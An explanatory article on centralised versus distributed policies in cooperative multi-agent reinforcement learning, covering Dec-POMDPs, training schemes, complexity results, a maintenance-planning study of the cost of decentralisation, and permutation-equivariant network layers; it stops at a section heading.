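# Centralised policies for cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning with a variable number of agents

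## What is a centralised policy, and how does it differ from a distributed one?

In cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn by trial and error to maximise a shared reward. The agents may be robots in a warehouse, units in a computer game or traffic signals in a city. A policy is the rule that determines an agent's action from what it knows. Under a distributed policy, each agent chooses its action from its own observations alone, whereas under a centralised policy, every agent's action depends on the observations of the whole team. Most current methods produce distributed policies, partly because real teams cannot always communicate and partly because the number of possible combined actions grows exponentially with the size of the team.

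In single-agent reinforcement learning, the agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action, receives a numerical reward and arrives in a new state. It looks for the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards over time, usually with later rewards weighted less by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. Value-based methods, of which Q-learning is the best known, estimate Q(s, a), the expected discounted sum of rewards after taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible from then on. The agent then picks the action with the highest estimate. After each step, Q-learning moves its estimate a little towards r + γ max Q(s′, a′), the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. Policy gradient methods adjust the policy directly to make actions that turned out well more probable. Actor-critic methods combine the two by using a learned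 value estimate (the critic) to guide updates to the policy (the actor). Deep versions of these methods use neural networks instead of tables.

### A team with private observations

The standard model of a cooperating team is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. For example, the team might be ten warehouse robots that fetch requested shelves and carry them to a workstation. The state s is the full situation at one moment, including where every robot and shelf is, what each robot is carrying, and which shelves are on the request list. No robot sees all of it. Robot i receives an observation oᵢ, such as the contents of the floor squares around it, and picks an action aᵢ, which can be to go forward, turn left, turn right, load or unload, or wait. The ten observations together form the joint observation o, and the ten actions form the joint action a.

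The model uses three functions. The transition function gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and the joint action. The observation function gives the probability of each joint observation, given the joint action and the state it led to. The reward function R(s, a) gives the team a single number, for instance 1 whenever a robot delivers a requested shelf, and all ten robots receive that number whichever of them made the delivery. The full definition in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Amato, 2026) also includes the set of agents, a probability distribution over starting states, a horizon (the number of steps) and the discount factor.

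A robot can seldom choose a good action from one observation alone. For example, if it passed a requested shelf five steps ago, it can no longer see the shelf but would benefit from remembering it. A policy therefore takes as input a history hᵢ, the sequence of robot i's actions and observations so far. In practice, a recurrent neural network often maintains a running summary of this history. Amato warns that policies that use only the latest observation can be arbitrarily worse than policies with memory, although they do well when the agents observe nearly everything or when past information doesn't help.

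The two kinds of policy can now stand side by side, with h for the joint history (h₁, …, hₙ) of all n agents:

distributed: πᵢ(aᵢ | hᵢ)

centralised: πᵢ(aᵢ | h)

Each expression is the probability that agent i takes action aᵢ, and the two differ only in what appears to the right of the bar. If robot B's observations change while robot A's own history stays the same, A's action probabilities can change under a centralised policy but not under a distributed one. *Centralized Permutation Equivariant Policy for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Bollig and colleagues, 2025) gives a warehouse example where this matters. Robot A should fetch the second of two shelves when B is in one place and the first when B is in another, but if A cannot see B, the two situations look identical to it.

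Whether a policy is centralised depends on the information used to choose each action, regardless of where the computation happens. If every robot receives the whole joint observation, each can run the same deterministic centralised policy on its own processor and carry out its own part of the joint action.

### What free communication changes

If all the robots can share their observations at every step, with no delay or penalty, the team can act on the joint history. The states, actions, observations and rewards stay the same, but the model becomes a multi-agent POMDP. A single controller can then act for the whole team. At each step it reads the joint observation, appends it to the joint history, picks a joint action and sends each robot its part. The controller faces an ordinary single-agent problem with unusually large observations and actions, so any single-agent method applies. Q-learning,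 for instance, only needs joint histories in place of states and joint actions in place of individual actions.

Sharing observations also changes how hard the problem is in theory. *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem* proves that constructing an optimal team is in general NEXP-complete without communication but PSPACE-complete with free communication, and computer scientists believe the latter class to be much easier. This is despite the centralised controller having more policies to choose from. For example, suppose two robots each have two actions and two possible observations, and act for two steps. Each robot has three histories to plan for (the empty one and one per observation), which gives 2³ = 8 deterministic policies per robot and 64 for the pair. The controller has four joint actions and five joint histories, which gives 4⁵ = 1,024 policies.

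The set of centralised policies is larger but easier to search. The controller can work backwards from the last step and choose the best joint action for each joint history separately. Without communication, robot A must choose one action for each of its own histories, and each of those is compatible with many histories of robot B. A's best action then depends on what B would do in each of those histories, and B's depends on A in the same way, so no decision can be optimised independently of the others.

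Large teams remain difficult even with free communication. These complexity classes measure difficulty relative to the size of the problem's description, which grows exponentially with the number of robots if it includes a table of every joint action.

### Who sees what, in training and in execution

Training and execution are separate stages, and different information can be available in each. The learning algorithm needs the reward to improve the policy, but the agents can act without it. Amato's three schemes differ as follows.

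| Scheme | What the learning algorithm sees | What each agent's action can depend on |
|---|---|---|
| Centralised training and execution (CTE) | Joint history, joint action, joint observation, shared reward | Joint history |
| Centralised training with decentralised execution (CTDE) | The same, and possibly the true state | The agent's own history |
| Decentralised training and execution | One agent's history, action and observation, and the shared reward | The agent's own history |

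Only the first row yields a centralised policy. CTDE is by far the most popular scheme. It needs a separate training phase, typically in a simulator, where the algorithm can use any information the simulator contains. Afterwards, the agents act alone. Amato knows of no formal definition of CTDE and applies the term to any method that learns using information or coordination the agents will lack when they act.

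Fully decentralised learning makes the fewest assumptions and is the only option when agents must learn during deployment, without a shared training phase. In its simplest form, each agent runs Q-learning by itself and treats the others as part of the environment. Because the others are also learning, each agent's environment keeps changing, and Q-learning may never converge.

Researchers have tested all three schemes on warehouse robots. *Macro-Action-Based Multi-Agent/Robot Deep Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (Xiao, 2022) uses a task in which a robot arm finds tools and passes them to two mobile robots, which carry them to a human worker. In simulation, under one centralised policy, the second mobile robot waited at the table for the third and last tool, because carrying two tools in one trip was quicker than leaving the third to its partner. When Xiao ran the same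 policy with faster robots, the second robot left at once and the first came back for the last tool. Such a decision depends on where both mobile robots are, which the centralised controller can observe directly.

### Two things that are not centralised policies

The word "centralised" turns up in the names of many methods whose policies are distributed. The centralised critic is the commonest case. In an actor-critic method for teams, a critic may read the joint history while each actor reads only its own, and the update for agent i's policy follows the gradient

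E[ Q(h, a) ∇ log πᵢ(aᵢ | hᵢ) ].

The value estimate Q takes the joint history h and the joint action a as inputs, while the policy πᵢ takes only hᵢ. After training, the critic is no longer needed and the robots use only their actors. Amato adds that such a critic estimates the value of the current distributed policies, not of a centralised policy the team might have followed instead. A centralised critic can therefore improve the training signal, but it cannot let robot A respond to something that only robot B has seen.

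The second confusion comes from parameter sharing, which can make a distributed policy look centralised. When agents are interchangeable, researchers commonly train one network on the experience of all of them and give each agent a copy. Papoudakis, Christianos and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks*, also give the network the agent's identity, so that copies with the same weights can behave differently. The policy is still distributed, because each copy receives only its own agent's input. In *Cooperative Multi-Agent Control Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Gupta, Egorov and Kochenderfer (2017) write that "the control is decentralized but the learning is not." Amato accordingly classifies parameter sharing as CTDE.

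Khan, Zhang and colleagues (2018) use the term differently in *Scalable Centralized Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Policy Gradients*, where "centralized" means a single policy that all agents share. Their formal setup lets agents communicate their states before acting, but in the experiments every agent runs the shared network on its own observations, including in a survival game with 630 agents that each have a local view. The paper's only truly centralised policies are two baseline networks (nicknamed "Kitchensink") that take in all agents' observations and output actions for all of them. On a navigation task with three agents, one of these baselines learned quickly and performed very well. With ten agents, neither kept up with the shared policy, and Khan and colleagues considered them infeasible to train for the survival game. Despite its title, the paper therefore doesn't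 show that truly centralised policies scale to hundreds of agents.

### The size of a joint action

Why ten agents should be so much harder than three is partly a matter of counting outputs. A centralised policy can produce its joint action in three ways. A full joint output assigns one probability or value to every possible joint action. A factored policy gives each agent its own probabilities over its own actions, all based on the joint history, and draws the agents' actions independently of one another. An autoregressive policy picks the actions one agent at a time, each depending on the joint history and on the actions already picked. In symbols:

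full joint output: π(a | h)

factored: π₁(a₁ | h) × π₂(a₂ | h) × … × πₙ(aₙ | h)

autoregressive: π₁(a₁ | h) × π₂(a₂ | h, a₁) × … × πₙ(aₙ | h, a₁, …, aₙ₋₁)

If each agent has |A| actions, the full joint output needs |A|ⁿ numbers and the other two need n|A|. For the warehouse robots, with five actions each, that comes to:

| Robots | Joint actions (5ⁿ) | Per-agent outputs (5n) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 10 |
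| 3 | 125 | 15 |
| 5 | 3,125 | 25 |
| 10 | 9,765,625 | 50 |

A network whose last hidden layer has 256 units would need 2.5 billion weights to connect that layer to the 9,765,625 outputs, compared with 12,800 for the 50 outputs. Apart from the memory this requires, Q-learning takes a maximum over all joint actions at every update, and a team that explores by trial and error will never try most of them.

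Gupta and colleagues proposed the factored form for this reason. But in a pursuit game with eight pursuers on a 16 × 16 grid, a standard feed-forward network still learned worse policies under centralised control than under either scheme in which each pursuer acted on its own view. They concluded that the growth of the observation space would still make centralised controllers impractical for complex tasks. The number of possible joint observations rises exponentially with the size of the team, but the input vector, which joins the robots' observations end to end, grows only linearly. A plain network has to learn how to interpret a nearby shelf separately for each position in that vector, a weakness in its design that other architectures avoid.

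*Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (2017) reports that the centralised approach, in the form of single-agent learning over concatenated observations and combined actions, consistently failed on relatively simple cooperative problems. Later centralised methods succeeded by processing observations and choosing actions differently. AlphaStar, DeepMind's system for playing the strategy game StarCraft II, controls all of its units with one centralised agent. According to Amato, it processes the large observation with attention (a mechanism that weighs the parts of an input against each other) and samples the action autoregressively. The Multi-Agent Transformer (MAT) applies the same autoregressive approach to cooperative teams. Many papers classify MAT as CTDE, but Amato points out that it requires centralised execution because each agent's action depends on the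 other agents' observations and chosen actions.

### The base algorithms and the testbeds

Most experiments that compare the two kinds of policy start from the same few CTDE algorithms, which come in two families. Value decomposition methods give each agent its own value function Qᵢ and combine these, during training, into a value for the whole team. The combination must ensure that if every agent picks the action with its own highest value, the result is also the best joint action. The agents can then act separately, without searching over joint actions.

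VDN (value decomposition networks) adds the agents' values together. QMIX replaces the sum with a small mixing network whose weights depend on the state and are never negative, so a rise in one agent's value never lowers the team's. QPLEX splits each agent's value into the value of its best action and the shortfall of the action it took, then recombines the parts with positive weights. In principle, QPLEX can represent every team value that meets the condition, but Amato points out that implementations lose some of this generality when they compute those weights from the state instead of the joint history.

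The other family is actor-critic methods with a centralised critic. MAA2C gives each agent an actor and trains one critic to estimate the value of the environment's state. It uses each batch of experience for a single round of updates. MAPPO has the same kind of critic but uses the update rule of PPO, a single-agent method that limits how far the policy can move in one step, so it can use each batch several times. In their standard form, all five algorithms produce distributed policies. Xu and colleagues kept the training methods of four of them (all but VDN) and replaced the distributed policy network with a centralised one.

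Three testbeds also recur. In SMAC, the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, each agent controls one unit in a battle, and the team must destroy an enemy force that follows fixed policies. Agents see other units only within a certain radius, yet Amato describes the benchmark as nearly fully observable. RWARE, the Multi-Robot Warehouse, is close to the running example. Robots find requested shelves, deliver them to workstations and return them. Each robot sees a 3 × 3 patch of floor. The team is rewarded only when it completes a delivery, so it must make a long series of correct moves before it learns anything.

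In Spread, a two-dimensional navigation task in the Multi-Agent Particle Environment (MPE), agents must cover an equal number of landmarks without colliding. In the standard version, every agent observes the relative positions of all the others, so a distributed policy already receives most of the information a centralised one would, and comparing the two would show little. Xu and colleagues therefore prevented the agents from observing one another before making their comparison.

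## What does a team lose when each agent sees only its own observations?

The best centralised policy for a team is always at least as good as the best distributed one, because a centralised controller can reproduce any distributed policy. For the ten warehouse robots, the controller would receive the joint history and choose each robot's action by applying that robot's rule from the distributed policy to that robot's history alone. The robots would behave exactly as they do under the distributed policy, so the expected reward would be the same.

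Delayed sharing falls between full sharing and none. *Optimal and Approximate Q-value Functions for Decentralized POMDPs* (2011) proves that a team whose agents learn each other's observations after k steps can do at least as well as one whose agents wait k + 1 steps. A centralised policy corresponds to a delay of zero. This result helps in the search for the best distributed policy, because a program can discard a partial candidate if even free communication over the remaining steps would not lift it above the best complete policy found so far. On a four-step version of Dec-Tiger, a small test problem with two agents, the search took about 100 minutes with this rule and five days with a cruder rule that assumed the agents would see the true state.

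All of this concerns the best policy of each kind, which a learning algorithm may never find. In Gupta and colleagues' pursuit game, for example, a standard network learned worse policies under centralised control, although better ones must have existed.

### Two private bits

A small game shows that the difference can be real. Each of two agents sees a private random bit (x₁ or x₂) and answers with a bit of its own (a₁ or a₂). The team scores 1 when (a₁ XOR a₂) equals (x₁ AND x₂), and 0 otherwise, so the agents must give different answers when both see a 1 and the same answer in the other three cases. Physicists call this the CHSH game, after Clauser, Horne, Shimony and Holt.

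A centralised policy scores 1 every time by having agent 2 always answer 0 and agent 1 answer 1 only if both bits are 1. Agent 1 needs only one bit that it cannot see, and agent 2 needs none.

Under a deterministic distributed policy, agent 1 has one fixed answer for each bit it might see, a₁(0) and a₁(1), and agent 2 likewise has a₂(0) and a₂(1). To win in every case, these four answers would have to satisfy four requirements:

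| x₁ | x₂ | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | a₁(0) = a₂(0) |
| 0 | 1 | a₁(0) = a₂(1) |
| 1 | 0 | a₁(1) = a₂(0) |
| 1 | 1 | a₁(1) ≠ a₂(1) |

The first three rows force all four answers to be equal, which contradicts the last row. Any such policy therefore fails in at least one of the four equally likely cases, so the best possible score is 0.75. Two agents that always answer 0 achieve this score, as *Learning to Coordinate via Quantum Entanglement in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out.

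Random choices don't help, even if the agents share the same coin flips. The lecture notes *Quantum Computing* (2019) explain that a randomised strategy is a probability distribution over deterministic ones. Its score is therefore an average of their scores, none of which exceeds 0.75.

A different training method would not raise the limit either, because the limit applies to every distributed policy. When *Quantum Advantage in Multi Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained ordinary agents on a repeated version of the game, they converged at or below 0.75. Agents that share entangled quantum particles can do better without exchanging messages, but *Consequences and Limits of Nonlocal Strategies* gives their best score as about 0.85, below the centralised policy's 1.

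### When the gap vanishes

Now suppose the team scores 1 when each agent's answer matches its own bit. Each agent copies the bit it sees, so the team scores 1 every time and a centralised policy can't do better. The agents' observations are the same as before, so whether hidden information lowers the team's score depends on the reward as well as on the observations.

In general, the gap is zero exactly when at least one optimal centralised policy bases each agent's action only on that agent's own history. Agents can follow such a policy without sharing anything. Conversely, any distributed policy that does as well as the centralised optimum is itself an optimal centralised policy of this form.

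One way to meet the condition is for all agents to observe the same things. Amato notes that a centralised policy is then trivial to decentralise. The agents still have to agree on which optimal policy to follow, because if two joint actions are equally good and each agent picks a different one, the resulting mixture may be bad.

The condition also holds when the team's task is a collection of separate tasks. For example, ten robots might work in ten unconnected warehouses, with a team reward equal to the total number of deliveries. If nothing that happens in one warehouse affects or gives information about another, each robot can maximise its own deliveries.

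A team can lose reward when each agent sees only its own observations, even if the agents' surroundings are independent. In the two-bit game, neither bit carries information about the other and neither agent can affect what the other sees. The team still loses reward because the reward depends on how the two answers fit together.

In the warehouse example from Xu and colleagues, robot A's best shelf depends on the position of robot B, which A cannot see, so the example fails the condition for the same reason. The robots could agree in advance that A always takes the first shelf and B the second. They would then never go to the same shelf, but in one of the two situations they would travel further than necessary. Such conventions let a distributed team coordinate without communication, but the team will sometimes follow the convention when another choice would be better.

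### How large the gap can be

How much the team loses can depend more on the penalty for failing to coordinate than on the quality of the agents' information. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) shows this with two rescuers looking for a victim who is equally likely to be behind the left or the right door. Each rescuer gets a private signal that is correct with probability 0.8, then enters a door. The team scores 10 if both pick the victim's door, −10 if both pick the other door, and a penalty p if they split up.

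Both signals are correct with probability 0.64, both are wrong with probability 0.04, and they disagree with probability 0.32. A centralised planner follows the signals when they agree. When they disagree, the evidence cancels out, so the planner sends both rescuers through the same arbitrary door, for an expected score of 0. Its overall expected score is 0.64 × 10 − 0.04 × 10 = 6.0.

If each rescuer instead follows their own signal, they split up whenever the signals disagree, and their expected reward is 6.0 + 0.32p. They could also ignore their signals and always enter the same door, which gives 0 on average.

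| Penalty p | Best distributed policy | Its expected score | Centralised score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | Each follows its own signal | 5.36 | 6.0 | 0.64 |
| −20 | Both always enter the same door | 0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |

Following the signals yields 6.0 + 0.32p, where p is the penalty. This reaches zero at p = −18.75, and with any harsher penalty the best distributed policy ignores the signals, even though they are right 80% of the time. At a penalty of −20, for example, following them would yield −0.4. Garrido-Merchán concludes that when agents in a benchmark ignore their observations, they may have learned the best distributed policy available to them.

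The planner in this example helps only by keeping the rescuers together. It gains nothing from a better guess about the victim's location. When the signals agree, the rescuers would have gone to the same door anyway, and when they disagree, the combined evidence doesn't indicate which door to choose.

### Why the distributed problem is harder to solve

Private observations also make the best policy harder to find. *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, 2013) compares planning problems with a fixed number of steps, smaller than the number of states. The middle row of this table applies to a team with free communication.

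| Model | Who decides, and on what basis | Complexity | Time for an exact solution in the worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| MDP | One controller that sees the state | P-complete | Polynomial |
| POMDP | One controller that sees observations | PSPACE-complete | Exponential with known methods |
| Dec-POMDP | Two or more agents with private observations | NEXP-complete | Most likely doubly exponential |

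"Doubly exponential" means that the exponent grows exponentially with problem size. The table also does not show how certain each result is. Computer scientists believe, but have not proved, that POMDPs have no polynomial-time solution. Bernstein and colleagues proved this for Dec-POMDPs, because NEXP is known to contain problems that no polynomial-time algorithm can solve.

Their argument turns a tiling puzzle into a task for two agents. The puzzle is to decide whether an n × n grid can be filled with given types of tile, under rules about which types may sit next to or above one another. In the task, the environment picks two squares at random. It reveals the position of one to agent 1 and the other to agent 2, one binary digit at a time. Each agent then names a tile for its square. If the two squares are the same, the tiles must match, and if the squares are neighbours, the tiles must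 obey the rules. The team receives 0 if the answers pass these checks and −1 if they don't.

In a deterministic distributed policy for this task, each agent assigns one tile to every square, so its policy is a completed grid. The team can be sure of receiving 0 only if the puzzle has a solution. For a grid of 1,024 × 1,024 squares, the environment reveals both positions in only 40 steps, but each agent's policy must specify a tile for more than a million squares.

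A centralised controller would have a much easier job because it sees both squares and only needs two tiles that fit that particular pair. It can put one tile on a square when asked about the neighbour to the right and a different tile on the same square when asked about the neighbour below, so it could pass every check even in some puzzles that have no solution. The two-bit game has the same structure on a small scale, since each of its four cases is easy to satisfy but no fixed set of answers satisfies them all.

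Some distributed problems are easier. Garrido-Merchán lists one NP-complete class in which each agent fully observes its own part of the state, the parts evolve independently and only the reward connects them. Letting agents communicate does not necessarily make planning easier. In *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*, Goldman and Zilberstein (2011) examined several classes between P and NEXP and found that communication could improve performance but left the worst-case complexity of each class unchanged. The drop to PSPACE requires free communication at every step.

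These results describe the worst case for exact planning with a known model. Reinforcement learning produces approximate policies, so the loss in practice has to be measured.

### Measuring the loss in maintenance planning

Measuring the loss requires knowing how well the best centralised policy would do, which nobody can compute for most benchmarks. In *The price of decentralization in managing engineering systems through multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Bhustali, Morato and colleagues (2026) therefore built systems small enough for a near-optimal centralised solution.

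Each of their main systems has four components, each managed by one agent. A component is undamaged, badly damaged or failed, and at every step its agent can do nothing, inspect it or repair it. In one step, an undamaged component has an 18% to 28% chance of becoming badly damaged, and a badly damaged one has a 13% to 22% chance of failing. Repairs cost between 30 and 90, depending on the component, and inspections between 3 and 8. Interventions also incur a mobilisation cost of 4, which gives the agents a reason to coordinate their timing.

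The system works as long as at least k of its four components work. A 4-out-of-4 (series) system fails if any component fails, while a 1-out-of-4 (parallel) system fails only if all four do. At each step, the cost model multiplies a penalty of 750 by the probability of system failure. The team tries to minimise its total expected cost, with a discount factor of 0.8.

No agent sees the true condition of its component. Each agent instead receives the probabilities of the three possible conditions, which a standard calculation updates after every action and every imperfect inspection. A distributed policy uses only the probabilities for the agent's own component, while a centralised policy uses the probabilities for all four components.

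Bhustali and colleagues define the price of decentralization as

(C_dec − C\*) / C\* × 100%,

where C_dec is the expected cost of the distributed policy and C\* is that of the best centralised policy. They estimated C\* with SARSOP, a planning algorithm that works from a complete model of the system and calculates upper and lower bounds on the optimal cost. After 48 hours, the bounds had not met in any of the four systems. In the parallel system they stood at 43.67 and 51.82, and SARSOP's policy cost 50.41 in simulation. The true optimum may be lower, in which case the published prices are too small.

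They compared SARSOP with nine learning algorithms. Three of these use all four components' probabilities when they act:

- DDQN, a form of Q-learning, estimates a value for each of the 81 joint actions.
- JAC, an actor-critic method, assigns a probability to each of the 81 joint actions.
- DCMAC, also an actor-critic method, has a factored policy, so it picks the four agents' actions independently.

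MAPPO, QMIX, VDN and IACC are CTDE methods. The first three work as described earlier, while IACC combines local actors with a centralised critic and learns from stored experience. The other two methods, IAC and IPPO, use only local information in both training and execution. The suffix PS means that the agents share one network's parameters.

Bhustali and colleagues trained each algorithm ten times on each system, with different random seeds. They saved the policy at 11 points during training, tested each version in 100,000 simulated runs and kept the best one. They also tuned a simple rule, or heuristic, for inspecting the riskiest components at regular intervals and repairing those with enough damage. The results for the parallel system follow.

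| Method | What each action depends on | Cost of best training run | Excess over SARSOP | Cost of worst training run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SARSOP | All components | 50.41 | – | – |
| DDQN | All components | 50.81 | 0.8% | 51.25 |
| JAC | All components | 50.89 | 1.0% | 53.87 |
| IACC-PS | Own component | 53.58 | 6.3% | 58.61 |
| DCMAC | All components | 53.83 | 6.8% | 54.16 |
| MAPPO-PS | Own component | 54.16 | 7.4% | 65.67 |
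| IPPO-PS | Own component | 54.75 | 8.6% | 62.58 |
| QMIX-PS | Own component | 56.71 | 12.5% | 64.08 |
| IAC-PS | Own component | 57.90 | 14.9% | 222.24 |
| VDN-PS | Own component | 58.18 | 15.4% | 65.85 |
| Heuristic | – | 70.19 | 39.2% | – |

Across the decentralised algorithms, the mean price was 0.3% in the series system and 10.3% in the parallel system. For the systems in between, the best costs give means of 2.2% when three components must work and 5.6% when two must. Bhustali and colleagues include DCMAC in these averages because it chooses actions separately; without it, the mean for the parallel system would be 10.9%. The price also rose as fewer components had to work in systems of two and three components, and when they removed the mobilisation cost and halved the failure penalty.

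Redundancy makes the agents' decisions depend on each other. In a series system, an agent whose component has failed should generally repair it whatever the others' condition. In a parallel system, a repair may waste money if another component is in good condition, and the agent can't see whether one is. SARSOP, DDQN and the best JAC run all maintained the two components that were cheapest to repair, inspected them to keep track of their condition, and let the other two fail.

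### Missing information and imperfect learning

Bhustali and colleagues say that the measured loss in performance can include other errors as well as the effect of missing information. These errors arise because the networks only approximate the ideal policy and training doesn't find the best approximation.

DCMAC shows how large these errors can be. It sees all four components, so its 6.8% excess cannot come from missing information, yet that excess is more than half the average loss from decentralisation. A factored policy could in principle match the optimum, because an optimal centralised policy can be deterministic, and a deterministic policy splits into one action per agent without loss. However, the best DCMAC run maintained only one component. Bhustali and colleagues suspect the cause is that DCMAC adjusts each agent's action probabilities independently, which also leads it to a poor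 solution in the Climb Game, a simple one-step coordination problem. Its policy network was also less than a fifth the size of JAC's.

The best IACC-PS run did slightly better than DCMAC even though each of its agents saw only one component. Two agents repaired their components every five steps, one starting at step 4 and the other at step 7, so from step 4 onwards one of the two components had always been repaired within the last three steps. Neither agent had a clock, but without inspections, an agent's estimate of its component's condition gets worse in the same way after every repair, so the agent can use that estimate to decide when to act.

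This run also shows that private observations alone need not raise the team's cost by more than 6.3% over SARSOP's policy, since a distributed policy with a cost of 53.58 exists. The true figure could be much smaller, because nobody has computed the best distributed policy for this system. But the run was exceptional, as the other nine IACC-PS runs all had higher costs than the worst DCMAC run.

In the 3-out-of-4 system, QMIX-PS, with local inputs, did better than the three centralised learners. It came within 1.7% of SARSOP, while they were between 2.4% and 2.9% above it. Learning errors reversed the expected order, since SARSOP found a better centralised policy that none of the three learned.

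### Value decomposition and redundancy

The two value decomposition methods did very well in the series system, where the best VDN-PS run matched SARSOP to within sampling error, but they were among the worst methods in the parallel system. Bhustali and colleagues explain this with a one-step game in which two components have both failed and each agent either repairs its own component or does nothing.

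Suppose that repairs cost agent 1 three points and agent 2 two points, and that system failure costs 20. The team's rewards are then:

| Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Parallel system | Series system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Nothing | −20 | −20 |
| Nothing | Repair | −2 | −22 |
| Repair | Nothing | −3 | −23 |
| Repair | Repair | −5 | −5 |

In the parallel system, only agent 2 should carry out a repair, but VDN has to represent the team's value as a sum of one number for each agent's action. If it fits all four rows equally well, agent 1's preference depends on its average reward for each action. In the parallel system, repairing averages −4 and doing nothing averages −11, so agent 1 prefers to repair by 7 points. In the series system the averages are −14 and −21, so its preference is the same. Agent 2 prefers to repair by 8 points in both systems. VDN therefore has both agents repair in both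 systems, which is right for the series system but gives a reward of −5 instead of −2 in the parallel one.

QMIX is more flexible, but it requires that raising one agent's value never lowers the team's value. In the parallel system, a repair by agent 1 helps if agent 2 does nothing and hurts if agent 2 also repairs, so no single ranking of agent 1's actions is right in both cases. Bhustali and colleagues conclude that QMIX cannot represent the optimal joint action, but they prove only that it cannot reproduce the whole reward table. QMIX could still rank the best joint action first while misestimating the value of another, so whether it picks the best one depends on which errors remain after training.

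The loss in this example comes entirely from how the algorithm represents the team's value, not from missing information. Both agents know that both components have failed, and the rule "agent 2 repairs, agent 1 does nothing" is an optimal distributed policy.

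## How can one network read any number of observations and return an action for each agent?

A centralised policy needs a network that takes the joint observation and returns action probabilities or action values for every agent. The simplest option is a multilayer perceptron (MLP), in which every unit computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and applies a nonlinear function to it. The designer concatenates the agents' observations into one vector and divides the network's outputs into one block per agent.

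### Problems with one long vector

Suppose each of the ten warehouse robots observes 20 numbers and has five actions. The MLP then has 200 inputs and 50 outputs. An eleventh robot would add 20 inputs and five outputs, and the network has no weights for them, so the designer would have to build and train a larger network. *SPECTra* describes this dependence on a fixed team size as a weakness of many multi-agent architectures.

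The MLP also has to learn the same pattern separately for each robot, because each robot's observation has its own first-layer weights. If robot 3 learns to wait when another robot blocks the aisle ahead, the update changes the weights attached to inputs 41 to 60 and leaves the other nine robots' weights unchanged.

The order in which the designer lists the robots also affects the result. For example, suppose a linear layer for two robots has outputs y₁ = x₁ + 2x₂ and y₂ = 3x₁ + x₂. If the robots observe 1 and 3, the outputs are 7 and 6. If the designer lists them in the opposite order, the outputs are 5 and 10, so the robot that observes 1 now gets 10 instead of 7, although nothing in the warehouse has changed. Liu, Yeh and Schwing (2020) describe the same fault in centralised critics in *PIC*. Ten robots can be listed in 3,628,800 different orders, and an MLP treats each as a different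 input.

### Equivariance and invariance

A function is permutation equivariant if reordering its inputs reorders its outputs in the same way, and permutation invariant if reordering its inputs leaves its output unchanged. Suppose robots A, B and C observe the numbers 1, 3 and 5 respectively. Taking the mean of these observations is invariant, and subtracting that mean from each observation is equivariant.

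| Order of the list | Observations | Observations minus mean | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 1, 3, 5 | −2, 0, 2 | 3 |
| C, A, B | 5, 1, 3 | 2, −2, 0 | 3 |

If x is the list of observations and P is any reordering, the two definitions are:

equivariant: f(Px) = P f(x)

invariant: F(Px) = F(x)

A centralised policy should normally be equivariant, so that robot A gets the same action probabilities wherever it appears in the list. An estimate of the whole team's value should be invariant to the order of the list. Both requirements assume that the robots differ only in what they observe. If a team contains several kinds of robot, the designer can include each robot's kind in its observation, as SMAC does with unit types on maps with several.

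### Deriving the GLPE layer

The Global-Local Permutation Equivariant (GLPE) network of Xu and colleagues is equivariant by construction, so it does not have to learn equivariance. Its derivation starts from the forms an equivariant function can take.

Robot A's output may depend on all three observations, but swapping B and C in the list must not change it. If A and B swap places, they must also swap outputs, so the same rule has to apply to both. A single function g therefore determines the output for every robot:

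fᵢ(x) = g(x, xᵢ).

Here xᵢ is robot i's own observation, and g is invariant to the order of the observations in x.

The next step is to find a form for g that a network can learn. Zaheer, Kottur and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Sets*, studied invariant functions of the form

ρ( Σⱼ φ(xⱼ) ).

The function φ transforms each observation separately, and ρ transforms the sum of the results. Any function of this form is invariant, because a sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms. For example, φ(x) = e⁵ˣ and ρ(s) = ln(s)/5 turn the observations 1, 3 and 5 into 5.00001, which is almost exactly their maximum.

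Zaheer and colleagues proved that every invariant function has this form if the elements come from a countable set. For real-valued inputs, they proved it only for sets of a fixed size. *On Deep Set Learning and the Choice of Aggregations* (2019) gives the later result that, for continuous functions on sets of at most p real numbers, φ needs to output no more than p numbers per element.

This form still has to make room for xᵢ. In principle, both φ and ρ could change with it, but the network would then have to evaluate φ for every pair of robots. The GLPE layer instead brings xᵢ back as an additive bias, so all the robots can share one summary of the team. With a mean in place of the sum, the layer becomes

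yᵢ = v(xᵢ) + tanh( v_pool( mean(x) ) ).

Both v and v_pool are one-layer networks, and each uses the same weights for every robot. The function tanh maps any number to a value between −1 and 1.

For example, let v(x) = 2x and v_pool(m) = 0.5m. The observations 1, 3 and 5 have a mean of 3, so the team term is tanh(1.5) = 0.905 for every robot.

| Robot | Observation | Own term | Team term | Output |
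|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 0.905 | 2.905 |
| B | 3 | 6 | 0.905 | 6.905 |
| C | 5 | 10 | 0.905 | 10.905 |

Listing the robots in the order C, A, B gives 10.905, 2.905 and 6.905, so each robot keeps its output. If a fourth robot with an observation of 7 joins, the mean rises to 4, and the same two functions produce four outputs.

Zaheer and colleagues arrived at almost the same layer by asking which linear maps are equivariant. For three robots with one number each, a linear map has nine weights, one from each robot's input to each robot's output. They proved that the map is equivariant only if the three weights from a robot to itself are equal and the six weights between different robots are also equal. This leaves two free weights. An equivariant map for ten robots also has two, whereas an unrestricted map has a hundred. Robot i's output is λxᵢ + γ Σⱼ xⱼ, which is again a term for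 the robot itself plus a term for the team.

### Stacking layers and adding memory

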